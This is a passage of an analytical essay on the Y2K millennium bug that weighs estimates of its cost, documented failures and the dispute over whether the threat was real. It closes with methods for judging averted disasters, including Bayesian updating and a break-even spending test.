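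Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that Gartner also sold advice on Y2K, so alarming figures were good for its business. But Strassmann (1997) argued that $600 billion was too low. He put the American cost alone at $294 billion and argued that the rest of the world, which had 84 per cent of the software, would have to spend far more than another $300 billion. About a third of his American total, $100 billion, was Capers Jones's estimate for the cost of lawsuits, few of which were ever brought.

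Other forecasts were of the damage Y2K would do. Computerworld reported that Nick Gogerty, an analyst at International Monitoring in London, expected $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide, not counting litigation and insurance. This figure can't sensibly be compared with the cost of repairs, since the repairs were meant to prevent the damage.

Estimates made after the rollover were not much firmer. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives a world total of $500 billion, which it attributes to a *Newsweek* journalist. A footnote gives a rival estimate of $320 billion from the research firm International Data Corporation (IDC). Thomas gives a range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that it is "not well evidenced". Twenty years after the rollover, The Conversation repeated the $300 billion figure without a source and adjusted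 it for inflation to $460 billion.

IDC's total is probably the best of these, because the firm at least surveyed American organisations about their spending. There is much less evidence for other countries.

### The American, federal and Australian figures

The usual figure for Y2K's cost to the United States, $100 billion, comes from the Commerce Department. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999) published it six weeks before the rollover, based on two estimates.

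Federal Reserve staff used companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission to estimate that Y2K spending from 1998 to 2000 was $65 billion. Business accounted for $50 billion of that, a figure the staff thought might be too low. IDC surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses and estimated spending of $114 billion from 1995 to 2001. Its figure for 1998 to 2000 was $66 billion, almost the same as the Federal Reserve's.

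This agreement is the best evidence for the American total, but it has limits. IDC ran its surveys in early 1999, so the roughly 30 per cent of its $114 billion that fell in 1999 or later was still largely a forecast. IDC also left out legal fees and the chips in equipment other than computers. Both methods relied on organisations to decide what counted as Y2K spending. Brown and Campbell were confident only that the total would reach at least $50 billion and was unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

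Federal government spending is better documented, because agencies had to report it to OMB. The Clinton White House's *11th Quarterly Report* gives $8.38 billion, and the Senate committee's report gives $8.34 billion in one place and $8.5 billion in another. These differences are far smaller than those among the world totals.

The figure of A$12 billion for Australia comes from a ministerial press release of 2000. Quiggin thinks it may be too high, because the national government expected to spend only A$544 million on its own programme, even though the government was more systematic than most organisations. The American federal government accounted for about 8 per cent of total American spending. If the same were true in Australia, the national total would be about A$6.5 billion. Quiggin may well be right, but the official figure is not absurd, since A$12 billion was about US$410 per person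 at the exchange rate of the time, not far above the American figure of $365.

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 1996 | $250 billion to $600 billion | Repairs worldwide | Lines of code times a price |
| Strassmann, 1997 | $294 billion | United States, including $100 billion for lawsuits | Forecast |
| Gogerty, before the rollover | $1.1 trillion | Damage worldwide | Forecast |
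| Commerce Department, 1999 | About $100 billion | Repairs in the United States | Company filings and surveys |
| IDC, cited in 2000 | $320 billion | Repairs worldwide, $134 billion of it American | Market research |
| US agencies, 1999 | $8.38 billion | Federal government only | Agencies' own estimates |
| Australian government, 2000 | A$12 billion | All of Australia | Press release |

### Replacements and lasting benefits

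Even an organisation with perfect accounts would have struggled to work out what Y2K cost it. Suppose a shop chain plans to buy new tills for $10 million in 2002, but buys them in 1999 because the old ones can't handle the year 2000. It may record the whole $10 million as a Y2K cost. But it would have bought the tills anyway, and at 7 per cent interest, paying three years early costs it only about $1.8 million.

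This was probably common. The Senate Special Committee found that a large share of Y2K spending came out of existing technology budgets, and the Commerce Department thought some of it was investment made earlier than planned. Cost figures also depend on whether they include staff time. IDC counted work by an organisation's own employees, whereas a company that added up only its suppliers' invoices would have reported a much lower cost for the same repairs.

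Early spending on Y2K repairs could still hurt a company. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest, spent $10 million on new tills and other equipment as part of its Y2K work. It then filed for bankruptcy protection, which it blamed in part on unexpected Y2K costs and slow sales.

Some of the money bought lasting improvements. Many organisations discovered that their lists of equipment and software were wrong or missing, and some documented their systems for the first time. The US Postal Service completely renovated its information systems. Thomas adds that companies learned more about their supply chains, and that more of them appointed a chief information officer who reported to a main board director. The Secretary of Transportation admitted to GAO that he had not fully recognised how much his sector depended on technology.

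Most of this evidence comes from people who had run or overseen Y2K programmes, and none of them estimated what the benefits were worth. Quiggin complains that Australia's only official account was a 17-page report and a press release, with no attempt to compare costs and benefits. Some of the new systems were not improvements. Thomas recalls that most companies that replaced systems could not resist adding features, which complicated the projects. Many then ran short of time before the deadline and cut back on testing.

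### Failures before and during the rollover

The Racal card machines that failed in British shops in December 1999 looked four working days ahead when they processed a sale, so they had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales, according to a news report that Thomas quotes. The fault affected about 5 per cent of the terminals that banks had supplied, and engineers had largely fixed it by the morning of 30 December.

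Apart from the satellite failure, the most worrying American fault at the rollover was in a system that warns of sudden wind changes near runways. It stopped working at eight sites, including Atlanta, Chicago and New York's LaGuardia. Staff restarted the computers, which took 5 minutes at one site and 2 hours 12 minutes at another. The FAA had no backup for the system, and GAO noted that the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe.

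British airfields were also lucky. At 4 am on 1 January, the instruments that measure visibility along the runway shut down after detecting that their date did not match the master computer's, but the weather was fine and nobody was flying.

Emergency services had problems for longer in the Navajo Nation, where seven of the eight police dispatch servers failed. Staff dispatched officers manually until 19 January, when technicians finished repairing the servers.

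The most widespread fault affected credit cards. More than 7,000 small merchants had not installed a software upgrade that the supplier said it had told them about in February 1999. Their systems made over 470,000 duplicate charges to customers. The card companies stopped processing payments for these merchants until they upgraded, and by 19 January 2000 more than 5,800 had done so.

Besides the 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, Medicare had a separate problem with payments. A bank could not receive payment instructions electronically from six of the programme's contractors, so they sent the instructions on diskettes by overnight mail until the bank repaired its software on 6 January. Hospitals and nursing homes received at least $50 million one day late. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, about $700,000 in tax payments arrived a day late, out of roughly $5 billion that it handled that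 day.

Failures in other countries are harder to assess. The Senate Special Committee listed hundreds from news services and other sources, but could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K had caused it. According to the list, a failed pump left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat, and a court system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. But the committee also listed Lamonts' bankruptcy and an emergency telephone failure in Minneapolis that it attributed to a system upgrade. The list is a good place to start an investigation, but the number of entries is not a reliable count of Y2K failures.

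### Later failures and bad replacements

Some faults appeared only when a system did a particular job for the first time in 2000. Oregon paid some child support and welfare benefits a day late. In Florida and Kentucky, fewer than 150 people in total had to claim unemployment benefit by post instead of by telephone. Guam's replacement systems were not ready, so its staff processed food stamps and other benefits by hand, as planned. The leap day then caused Louisiana's Medicaid system to fail for ten hours.

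Faulty repairs and hurried replacements also did damage. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix Y2K problems caused errors in water and rubbish bills, and 20,000 customers got correct bills a month late. A telephone company agreed to reprint the government listings in Milwaukee's directory because its updated software had filled them with errors.

A much more expensive failure happened in Australia, where Thomas later served as an expert witness. After a badly managed system replacement, a utility company could no longer issue accurate bills, collect direct debits or monitor its own finances. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Totals of Y2K failures usually leave out cases like this, because the new system's fault had nothing to do with dates.

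### The 15 reactor shutdowns

Thomas's list of failures begins with 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. He took the claim from a news agency story that is no longer online, and other reports contradict it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *All Nuclear Facilities in the United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) covers all 103 operating American plants. UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) gives an early count of five plants with minor problems. EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K* reports that officials knew of at least seven reactors with faults, all in support systems. A commission spokesman said none had disrupted a plant's performance. At Indian Point 2 in New York state, the fault was in an alarm for the position of the control rods, which regulate the reaction. The commission said operators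 could still move the rods and shut down the reactor.

Japan confirmed six minor faults, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). Three of them affected operations but not safety. At Fukushima, for example, three clocks jumped to 2036 and operators could not display the position of a control rod.

| Country | Reported faults | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least seven reactors | No disruption to plant performance |
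| Japan | Six faults | Three affected operations, none affected safety |
| Spain | One or two plants | Faults in non-critical computers |
| Ukraine | One plant | 45 per cent less power generated |

Thomas's claim is almost certainly wrong. The Ukrainian case, which comes from the Senate committee's unverified list, is the only one with a large effect on output, and even that plant kept generating. The faults in the table add up to 15, counting one Spanish plant. This may be a coincidence, particularly as six faults in Japan need not mean six reactors, but it suggests that somebody counted faults at nuclear plants and somebody else later called them shutdowns.

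### Wrong results for pregnant women

The most serious documented harm to patients came from errors in Down's syndrome screening in Sheffield, which went unnoticed for months. The screening has to account for the mother's age because the chance that a baby will have Down's syndrome rises with it. From January 2000, PathLAN, a laboratory computer system used in nine hospitals, calculated women's dates of birth incorrectly. Thomas reports that more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results. Women who should have been in the high-risk group were told that they needed no further tests.

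The fault came to light when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies being born with Down's syndrome. Far fewer than 150 babies must have been affected, because most pregnancies in the high-risk group are normal. But some parents lost the chance to find out during the pregnancy and decide what to do.

PathLAN had worked perfectly for the previous decade, and in 2000 it kept producing results that looked normal, so the staff had no obvious reason to doubt them. Checking a few calculated ages against the patients' records would probably have exposed the fault in the first week.

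### What went unreported

Most organisations had no duty to report a failure, and customers and shareholders might have taken a report as a sign of poor preparation. Surveys before the rollover found that over 70 per cent of companies had already experienced Y2K faults. The President's Council, whose final report Quiggin quotes, said the public was unaware of virtually all of these faults.

Official reporting was designed to detect disruption, so it missed most small faults. The Information Coordination Center in Washington asked whether a service was running normally, and an organisation that had fixed a fault within an hour could truthfully answer yes. On 3 January, Koskinen said some companies were probably having computer glitches without reporting them. American embassies could not check on private companies abroad as thoroughly as officials could at home.

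Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had reported failures in many of them. In Britain, surveys found computer failures at about 5 per cent of private firms. Some reports of failures were false. For example, someone posted online that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, but the Food and Drug Administration investigated and found that it had not.

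The failures missing from the record are probably mostly small, because a company can hide a wrong invoice much more easily than a bank can hide closed branches or a power company a blackout. The record is therefore good evidence that no such disaster happened, but poor evidence of how many faults there were. It is weakest for faults like PathLAN's, which users did not notice and so could not report.

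## The dispute over whether the Y2K threat was real

In a survey of 1,750 IT professionals and consumers in 2000, 63 per cent said that Y2K had been mostly hype. Many of the people who had run repair programmes were equally sure that they had prevented a disaster. The two sides often argue past each other, because "the threat was real" can mean at least three things:

1. Society would break down, with long interruptions to power, telephones and banking.
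2. Without repairs, many organisations would have suffered serious failures.
3. The money was well spent at the margin, so that even the last few billion dollars prevented more harm than they cost.

A person can accept the second claim and reject the other two without contradiction. A company may have needed to repair its payroll system and still have wasted money checking its lifts.

Quiggin set out the fullest sceptical case in 2004. He had been making much the same argument in the Australian press since 1998, so he was not relying on hindsight alone. He thinks the repairs prevented some fairly minor problems, but that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He argues mainly against the third claim, though much of his evidence also counts against the first.

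### Predictions of breakdown

The most alarming forecasts date from 1998. Retro Report's *From Y2K to 2038* replays news broadcasts from that year. In them, a Senate panel warned that power failures could hit up to 40 per cent of the country, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the risk of a global recession at 40 per cent. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, was more careful. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him as saying he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession.

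Fears for power stations and lifts rested heavily on the idea that their embedded systems would fail. Quiggin gave two reasons to doubt this. First, where a failure would be unacceptable, engineers usually add an independent backup or make the equipment fail safely, as with level-crossing barriers that drop when the power goes off. Second, a device that briefly loses power, for example during a battery change, also loses the date, so one that needed the right date to work would have failed long before 2000.

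The battery argument is incomplete, because a device that has lost the date may restart from some other valid date, whereas the rollover could produce an impossible result, like the zero that shut down the Australian aluminium plant in 1996. But Quiggin was right about most devices. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reports that in late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail, while tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested 0.001 per cent. John Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion, so the early forecast implied at least 600 million failures and the later estimate at most 500,000.

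In a January 2000 interview, *What Happened to Y2K?* (Office of International Information Programs, 2000), Koskinen explained that most chips did not use the date, but the software that controlled them sometimes did. At airports, for example, the runway lights worked whatever the date, but the system that switched them on and off depended on it. A repair team could therefore concentrate on the control systems.

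The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) also changed its view. In 1999 it warned that factory controllers with a Y2K fault tended to fail catastrophically. In its final report, it said that a "failure" of embedded equipment in electricity and telecommunications had often meant incorrect management information, while service continued.

Before the rollover, the American government had already stopped expecting a breakdown at home. In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that the power grids, telephone networks and main financial systems would make the transition successfully, though "not every system will be fixed" (Office of International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999).

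### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

If society was not going to break down, most organisations could have left their systems alone and repaired whatever failed. Quiggin argues that they should have done this, because little went wrong even where people had prepared little. Italy and Eastern Europe had few failures, and so did unprepared small businesses and schools. There were also few failures in 1999, although many faults should have appeared by then.

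In the journal version of his article, Quiggin makes an exception for mission-critical systems that must respond continuously to new data, such as an aeroplane's navigation system. If a program runs only once a night or once a month, its owner has time to correct a mistake and run it again. He adds that organisations cope with computer errors all the time, and that every leap year must have produced some wrong dates that nobody thought worth reporting.

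However, an ordinary bug usually affects one system at a time. If an organisation has five repair teams and each fault takes a team three days to fix, 50 faults appearing on the same morning would take 30 days. Hiring help would be difficult if every other organisation had the same problem that week.

Quiggin replies that the faults would not have appeared all at once. Payroll and accounting programs process dates that extend different distances into the past and future, and many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999. If the 50 faults appear one a week, the five teams can easily keep up.

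Koskinen agreed that many smaller organisations had made late, ad hoc repairs and fared well. But large organisations had millions of lines of code to fix. Federal agencies started coordinated work in 1995 and were still working on it in mid-1999. If everybody had waited until early 1999, he said, the big banks would never have finished. The two men therefore disagree mainly about how many systems were too large or important to leave until they failed, and Quiggin says only that there were few.

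### Faults found before the date

Tests before 2000 showed that some important systems would have failed. Chrysler's plant test is one example, and Thomas lists others. Britain's Ministry of Defence admitted that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired back because of a fault in the field equipment that activates it. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. The US Coast Guard found faults that would have made ships lose steering control. BP's exploration business told its consultants that one error they had found on its oil platforms justified its entire Y2K programme.

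This evidence varies in quality. *The Times* reported the Rapier fault in December 1998. The BP remark reached Thomas through his own consultants, who had found the error and so had an interest in its being seen as important. He took the Swedish and Coast Guard cases from a web page that collected Y2K incidents, so they deserve more caution.

A successful test of this kind proves that the fault existed and would have appeared if nobody had repaired or replaced the system, but not how much harm would have followed. Chrysler's staff could probably have forced the doors and recorded their hours on paper, and because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, they might have had a weekend to prepare. The Swedish reactor stopped, which is an expensive but safe response to a computer failure.

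The Rapier fault is harder to dismiss. An army that waited for systems to fail before fixing them might have discovered it only during an air attack. Fix on failure is a poor policy for any equipment that people seldom use but need urgently when they do.

Dramatic cases are also poor evidence of how common the faults were, since few people publicise a test that found nothing. Kraft's results are more useful because they include the clean tests. About 829 of its 832 controllers had no fault. Kraft still had to test them all, because it had no other way to find the 3 that might have spoiled its food. Another company with the same models could have avoided much of the work by asking Kraft for its results.

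### Gartner's forecast and the quiet of 1999

Gartner estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of 2000. Quiggin used these figures, which put nearly twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999, to argue against the people who were worried. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for such failures in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

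One year without critical failures does not quite justify an estimate of zero. If such failures occur independently at an average of three a year, about one year in twenty will have none. At Gartner's ratio, an average of three in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. That would still have been far from a breakdown of society, so this correction only slightly weakens Quiggin's argument.

A more serious objection is that organisations had already repaired many of their critical systems by 1999, so the repairs partly explain the quiet. Quiggin can answer that some poorly prepared organisations also began their 2000 financial year without trouble. This answer works well for accounting programs but is weaker for systems that use only the current date, which could not fail before the rollover. A Gartner chart in the Senate committee's report has a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover.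 The American wind-shear warning system and the satellite ground station both failed then, with no sign of trouble in the 1999 figures.

Forecasts for the months after the rollover also proved too gloomy. In January 2000 a Computer Weekly article suggested only 5 per cent of the problems had emerged, and it listed sixteen further risky dates that year. According to the Senate committee, Gartner expected the peak in mid-2000. No peak came, and programmes that officials had planned to run for years closed within months. Repairs can explain some of this too, but the forecasters already knew about them in January.

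### What Italy, Russia and South Korea did

Italy is Quiggin's best example. Its official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November the British business group Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy had few reported failures.

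Italian documents confirm that the government started late. In February 1999 it sent parliament a bill, *Disposizioni urgenti per l'adeguamento dei sistemi informatici e computerizzati* (Senato della Repubblica, 1999), that would have let the committee demand information from public bodies and companies. The bill also provided 5 billion lire, a little under $3 million, for expenses such as monitoring, publicity, emergency planning and consultants, but no money for the repairs themselves.

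Large Italian companies had not waited for the government. In June 1999 the national energy regulator published guidelines, *Linee guida per affrontare e risolvere il problema del cambiamento di data* (Autorità per l'energia elettrica e il gas, 1999). They report that by the end of 1998 the energy companies Enel and Eni were well advanced with their repairs, and were running tests and preparing emergency plans. The companies reported this themselves in answer to a questionnaire. The regulator knew much less about some 200 small and medium-sized electricity suppliers and 800 gas suppliers. The insurer Unipol tested its entire system in an environment with the date set to 2000, and estimated the cost of adapting it at about 2 billion lire, or roughly $1 million.

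Thomas quotes an IDC estimate that Italy as a whole spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. The Cooperation Center divided such figures by each country's number of telephone lines, a rough guide to how much digital equipment it had. The result was $97 a line for Italy and $195 for the United States, so Italy did not ignore the problem.

The comparison makes Italy look more active than it was, however, because American organisations did most of their spending before 1999. IDC put total US spending at $134 billion, of which $34 billion fell in 1999. If Italy did half of its spending that year, it would have spent about $190 a line in total, compared with $780 in the United States, or about a quarter as much for a similar result.

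For the 50 countries in the Center's index, spending ranged from $318 per telephone line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Such a wide range makes it hard to believe the Center's view that costs were roughly proportional to each country's dependence on technology. Telephone lines may be a poor measure of that dependence, since a country can have many telephones and few computers.

Russia had less time and less money. In early 1999 a senior telecommunications official raised the estimated cost of repairs from $500 million to as much as $3 billion but did not say who would pay, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Dramatically Ups Estimate of Costs to Fight Computer Bug*. In September American officials still expected Russia to be unprepared (Foley, 1999). By then the Russian defence ministry had decided to skip line-by-line certification of its systems because it lacked time, according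 to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Russians Ask for Y2K help with Nukes* (1999).

Russia could fall back on manual work more easily than the United States. The U.S. Department of Energy reported that Russian and Ukrainian grid experts were confident they could run their networks by hand. The Senate committee adds that many countries simply set their computer clocks back, which was quick and cheap but temporary, and that many organisations put extra staff on duty. Romania had fewer incidents than usual. The official in charge there said it was as if the systems knew that people were watching, according to Deseret News' *What Y2K bug?*

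These cheap measures support Quiggin's view that some expensive repairs elsewhere could have waited. The evidence from South Korea is harder to use. Thomas reports that a court there summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900, and that a heating failure affected about 900 families. These were small problems for an industrial country, but they support the fix-on-failure approach only if Korean organisations had done little to prepare.

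American analysts had expected much worse problems abroad. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre suggests that they had wrongly assumed other countries did business the American way. Koskinen says that many power and telephone systems in developing countries used analogue controls, which did not use dates.

Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He also argues that if the usual account of Y2K was right, countries with a lot of old mainframe software should have had the most trouble. His point about Italy is good, but the one about mainframes is weaker. People were most afraid of losing power, and a country with old software in its banks may have analogue controls in its power stations.

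### Did early repairs protect late starters?

Thomas attributes the late starters' success mainly to spillover, meaning the protection that others' repairs and tools give to those who did not prepare. Early customers had pressed suppliers to correct their software and equipment. Late starters could use the corrected versions and buy much better tools for repairing their own code.

Information spread too. Koskinen recalls that people at first assumed lifts were at risk, but about a year of testing showed that they were not, so anyone who started later could ignore them. In mid-1999 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure for chemical plants on which systems were at risk and how to repair them. Multinational companies also helped directly. Motorola worked with its Asian suppliers to look for faults and paid for overtime to support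 paging and radio networks in Italy over the new year.

The first of Quiggin's two answers to this is that officials had called it crucial to check vast numbers of individual devices, and a check in America could not make a device in Italy safe. The Italian energy regulator lent this argument some support when it warned that a fault might affect only some of the chips in a production run. But so few chips failed that such faults can't have mattered much in practice.

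His objection works better for software that organisations had written themselves. An American bank's repairs did not fix an Italian bank's programs, though they helped make the tools cheaper. The Italian bank still had to repair its own code, as Unipol did, or accept the failures. Spillover can therefore explain why late repairs cost less, but not why a large organisation with faulty programs of its own would need no repairs.

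Quiggin's second answer is that if spillover protected Italy, Australia should have waited too. This is hard to refute in hindsight for a single country. But in 1996, people expected repair prices to more than double by 1998, so waiting seemed likely to cost more.

Waiting would also not have worked for everyone. Suppose it costs $100 million to find out which devices are safe, and each of ten countries then needs $20 million of repairs. If one country goes first and shares its results, it pays $120 million and the others pay $20 million each. If all ten wait, nobody has the results when the date arrives. The Cooperation Center says the early starters were those that depended most on technology and could not wait. The late starters' success is therefore a good argument for sharing the cost of early tests, but it does not show that those tests were unnecessary.

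### Small firms and unreported failures

The United States had more than 23 million small businesses, and surveys suggested that many were not ready, but few reported failures. The President's Council replied in its final report that firms tend not to report a problem they can fix quickly, and that companies had fixed most of the faults they met before 2000 without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin points out that this describes a successful "fix on failure" policy.

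Senator Bennett similarly argued in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that the press had underreported problems overseas because many people were too embarrassed to talk about them. This is probably true, but it adds little to the case that the threat was real. Hidden failures are mostly small, so a large number of them would suggest that organisations could cope.

Fix on failure was therefore a sensible policy for most small firms, with two reservations. Many of them probably relied on repairs that suppliers had already made to standard software. And a firm that waits for a failure may harm other people. Merchants who had not upgraded their card software, for example, charged customers more than once for the same purchase. The hospitals that used PathLAN could not fix a failure that nobody had noticed.

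### Why few people argued for spending less

Quiggin thinks consultants took advantage of an existing concern rather than inventing the problem. He sees the way organisations allocate blame as the more important cause of overspending.

| Advice | If a serious failure follows | If nothing serious happens |
|---|---|---|
| Repair everything | The adviser can say that everyone did their best | The adviser can credit the repairs |
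| Fix on failure | The adviser takes the blame and may face a lawsuit | The organisation saves money, but the adviser gains little |

Suppose full repair costs a company $1 million, while fix on failure carries a 2 per cent chance of a $10 million loss. The average loss is $200,000, so the company should wait. But a manager who would lose their job over a failure and gain little from saving the money will probably recommend the repair.

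Koskinen described the same pressure from a manager's point of view. If a company had a major failure in the first week of January, he said, its head could not excuse it by pointing to the money saved. At a June 1999 U.S. Senate hearing on federal Y2K spending, a senator noted that some people had compared questioning the cost to questioning a firefighter's use of water, and partly agreed.

Lawsuits made the difference sharper. Quiggin says American juries have little sympathy for organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk. If a jury would add $50 million in damages, the average loss in the example rises to $1.2 million, and the repair becomes worthwhile for the company as well as the manager. This may be a good result if the failure would do customers $50 million of harm, which the company would otherwise have ignored. The threat of damages leads to overspending only when juries award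 more than the harm done, or when firms fear they will.

Quiggin believes that only English-speaking countries made a large official effort, and he again points to lawsuits to explain why. Their legal systems give similar weight to private claims for damages, and alarming reports from America reached them quickly. The spending figures fit this explanation only partly. The Senate committee notes that some analysts put spending per person in Denmark and the Netherlands level with the United States, and Sweden spent more per telephone line. Fear of lawsuits may have raised spending in America and Australia, but Sweden must have had another reason, and the obvious candidate is its heavy dependence on computers.

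In the mid-1990s, the incentives favored neglect. Few senior managers were aware of the problem, and one who approved a repair budget would have spent money to prevent a failure that a successor might have to deal with. Quiggin's account explains the late 1990s much better than the years of neglect before them.

Quiggin suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate", who made the case against proposed saints. A sceptic with that job could question a Y2K budget without risking their career. But he doubts that even this would have prevented overspending altogether.

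### A verdict on each claim

The forecast that society would break down was wrong, and by late 1999 there was little reason to believe it. Koskinen claimed instead that if work had stopped at the level of early 1998, "the world as we knew it would end". He meant that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January, that banks could not have worked out what they owed, and that telephone and some power services would have deteriorated over time. The financial part is plausible. But even Quiggin wanted critical systems repaired, and the power stayed on in countries that had done far less than the United States, so a much smaller effort would very probably have prevented a general breakdown.

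**Many organisations would have suffered serious failures.** The evidence is strong for large organisations that depended on their own date-sensitive software. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or residents' benefits. The county had an interest in justifying its budget, but its estimate fits what other organisations found in tests. Twenty-five years after the rollover, Quiggin himself granted that Y2K "was a big deal" for programmers in big organisations with date-critical systems, and that the repairs succeeded.

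The claim is much weaker for other organisations. Quiggin sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, yet the advice it received included checking its microwave ovens.

**The claim that the money was well spent at the margin rests on untested judgements.** The Senate committee called the spending necessary because the risks of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort", but this compares the programme with doing nothing, not with a somewhat cheaper programme. Koskinen said that no bank, power company or telephone company he knew thought it could have done as well for half the money. The companies were well informed, but they were assessing their own decisions, and none had tried spending less.

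Quiggin's conclusion that most of the money was wasted also goes beyond his evidence. If organisations spent 80 per cent of their Y2K budgets on systems they could not safely leave to fail, his policy would have saved at most 20 per cent. He could be right if that share was only 30 per cent, but the national totals do not separate the two kinds of spending.

Some of the spending was wasteful even given what people knew at the time, such as replacing equipment that had never contained a clock. The first tests on lifts were worth paying for even though they found nothing, because nobody yet knew that lifts were safe. Repeating them in 1999, after the results were public, was much harder to justify. The English-speaking countries therefore probably spent too much at the margin, especially in the last year and on systems whose failure would have done little harm.

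## How to judge a warning after the disaster has not happened

A predicted disaster may not happen because the warning was wrong, because people acted on it, or because they were lucky, and on the day these cases look the same. To tell them apart, an investigator has to estimate what would have happened without the preventive work (the counterfactual). The public usually reaches a conclusion without such an estimate. In October 2003 Quiggin sampled 160 news stories that mentioned Y2K, and more than 100 of them referred either to an unfounded scare or to the boom in equipment sales.

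### A procedure

1. Write down exactly what each person predicted, and on what condition. "The power will fail" and "the power will fail unless the companies repair their control systems" are different predictions, and a quiet night after the repairs contradicts only the first.
2. Find people or places that had no protection, and see what happened to them.
3. Examine the faults that people found and removed, and work out what each would have done.
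4. Check whether harm fell as protection rose.
5. Model the world without the measures.
6. Judge the decision by what people knew when they made it.
7. Judge the last dollar separately from the first.

Forecasts change, so each one should be dated and judged separately. American officials expected much less trouble from Y2K in late 1999 than some of them had in 1998.

Checking whether harm fell as protection rose is hard because the places that expect the most trouble usually buy the most protection. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, dealt with this by comparing each American county with itself over time. They compared federal spending on preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning, with later damage from natural disasters. When preparedness spending in a county over two presidential terms was 1 per cent higher, damage in the next term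 was about 0.1 per cent lower. They also allowed for earlier damage, since a county that has just had a terrible flood will probably have less damage over the next few years whatever it spends.

From this they estimate that $1 of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about $3 to $27 based on its standard error, but even $3 would be a good return.

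### How much a quiet outcome proves

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses three numbers: how likely it seemed beforehand that the threat was serious, how likely the evidence was if the threat was serious, and how likely the evidence was if the threat was not serious. All the figures in this section are illustrative.

An observer might start with a 50 per cent belief that the threat was serious. If it was, organisations that prepared well would still have had a quiet night 90 per cent of the time, because their repairs worked. If it was not, they would have had one 98 per cent of the time. The chance of a serious threat and a quiet night is then 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and the chance of a minor threat and a quiet night is 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. After a quiet night, the observer's belief that the threat was serious falls only slightly, to 0.45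 ÷ (0.45 + 0.49), or 48 per cent.

An absence of failures among those who did not prepare is much better evidence, because they had no repairs to protect them. Each row of the table starts again from 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance if the threat was serious | Chance if it was not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet among the prepared | 90% | 98% | 48% |
| Quiet among the unprepared | 20% | 95% | 17% |
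| Quiet among the unprepared, with spillover | 60% | 95% | 39% |

Spillover weakens the evidence, because the unprepared may have had some protection from work done elsewhere. Much of the argument about Italy is over whether the right figure is nearer 20 per cent or 60 per cent.

Other evidence can raise the belief again. Suppose engineers had set clocks forward before the date and found that many important systems stopped. If that result was 90 per cent likely when the threat was serious and 30 per cent likely when it was not, a belief of 39 per cent would rise to 65 per cent.

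Combining evidence this way works only if each piece adds something new. An investigator who counted three quiet, unprepared countries as separate results, at 20 per cent against 95 each time, would end up below 1 per cent. But if all three bought the same corrected software, their quiet has a common cause, and the second and third countries add much less evidence than the first.

### The break-even test

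Whether the threat was real and whether the spending was sensible are separate matters. People insure houses that never burn down. Spending an amount C is justified if the chance of disaster is greater than

C ÷ (loss × share of the loss prevented).

Suppose a $300 billion programme would prevent 90 per cent of the losses from a $3 trillion disaster. It would save $2.7 trillion if the disaster came, so on average it is worth the money when the chance of disaster exceeds 300 ÷ 2,700, or about 11 per cent. At a 15 per cent chance, the spending would be justified, but the disaster would not happen 85 times in 100 even with no prevention.

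The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss, which is usually the least certain number. If the disaster would have cost $300 billion instead of $3 trillion, no probability could justify the programme. The formula also leaves out any harm the measures do, which should be added to the cost. It treats one large loss as no worse than many small ones with the same total. A society that might not recover from the disaster can reasonably pay more than the break-even amount, just as a family pays more for fire insurance than it expects to claim.

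A programme can pass this test as a whole and still be too big. In the next example, the programme spends the same $300 billion in three instalments, starting with the most useful repairs.

| Spending | Extra share of the loss prevented | Loss prevented if the disaster comes | Break-even chance |
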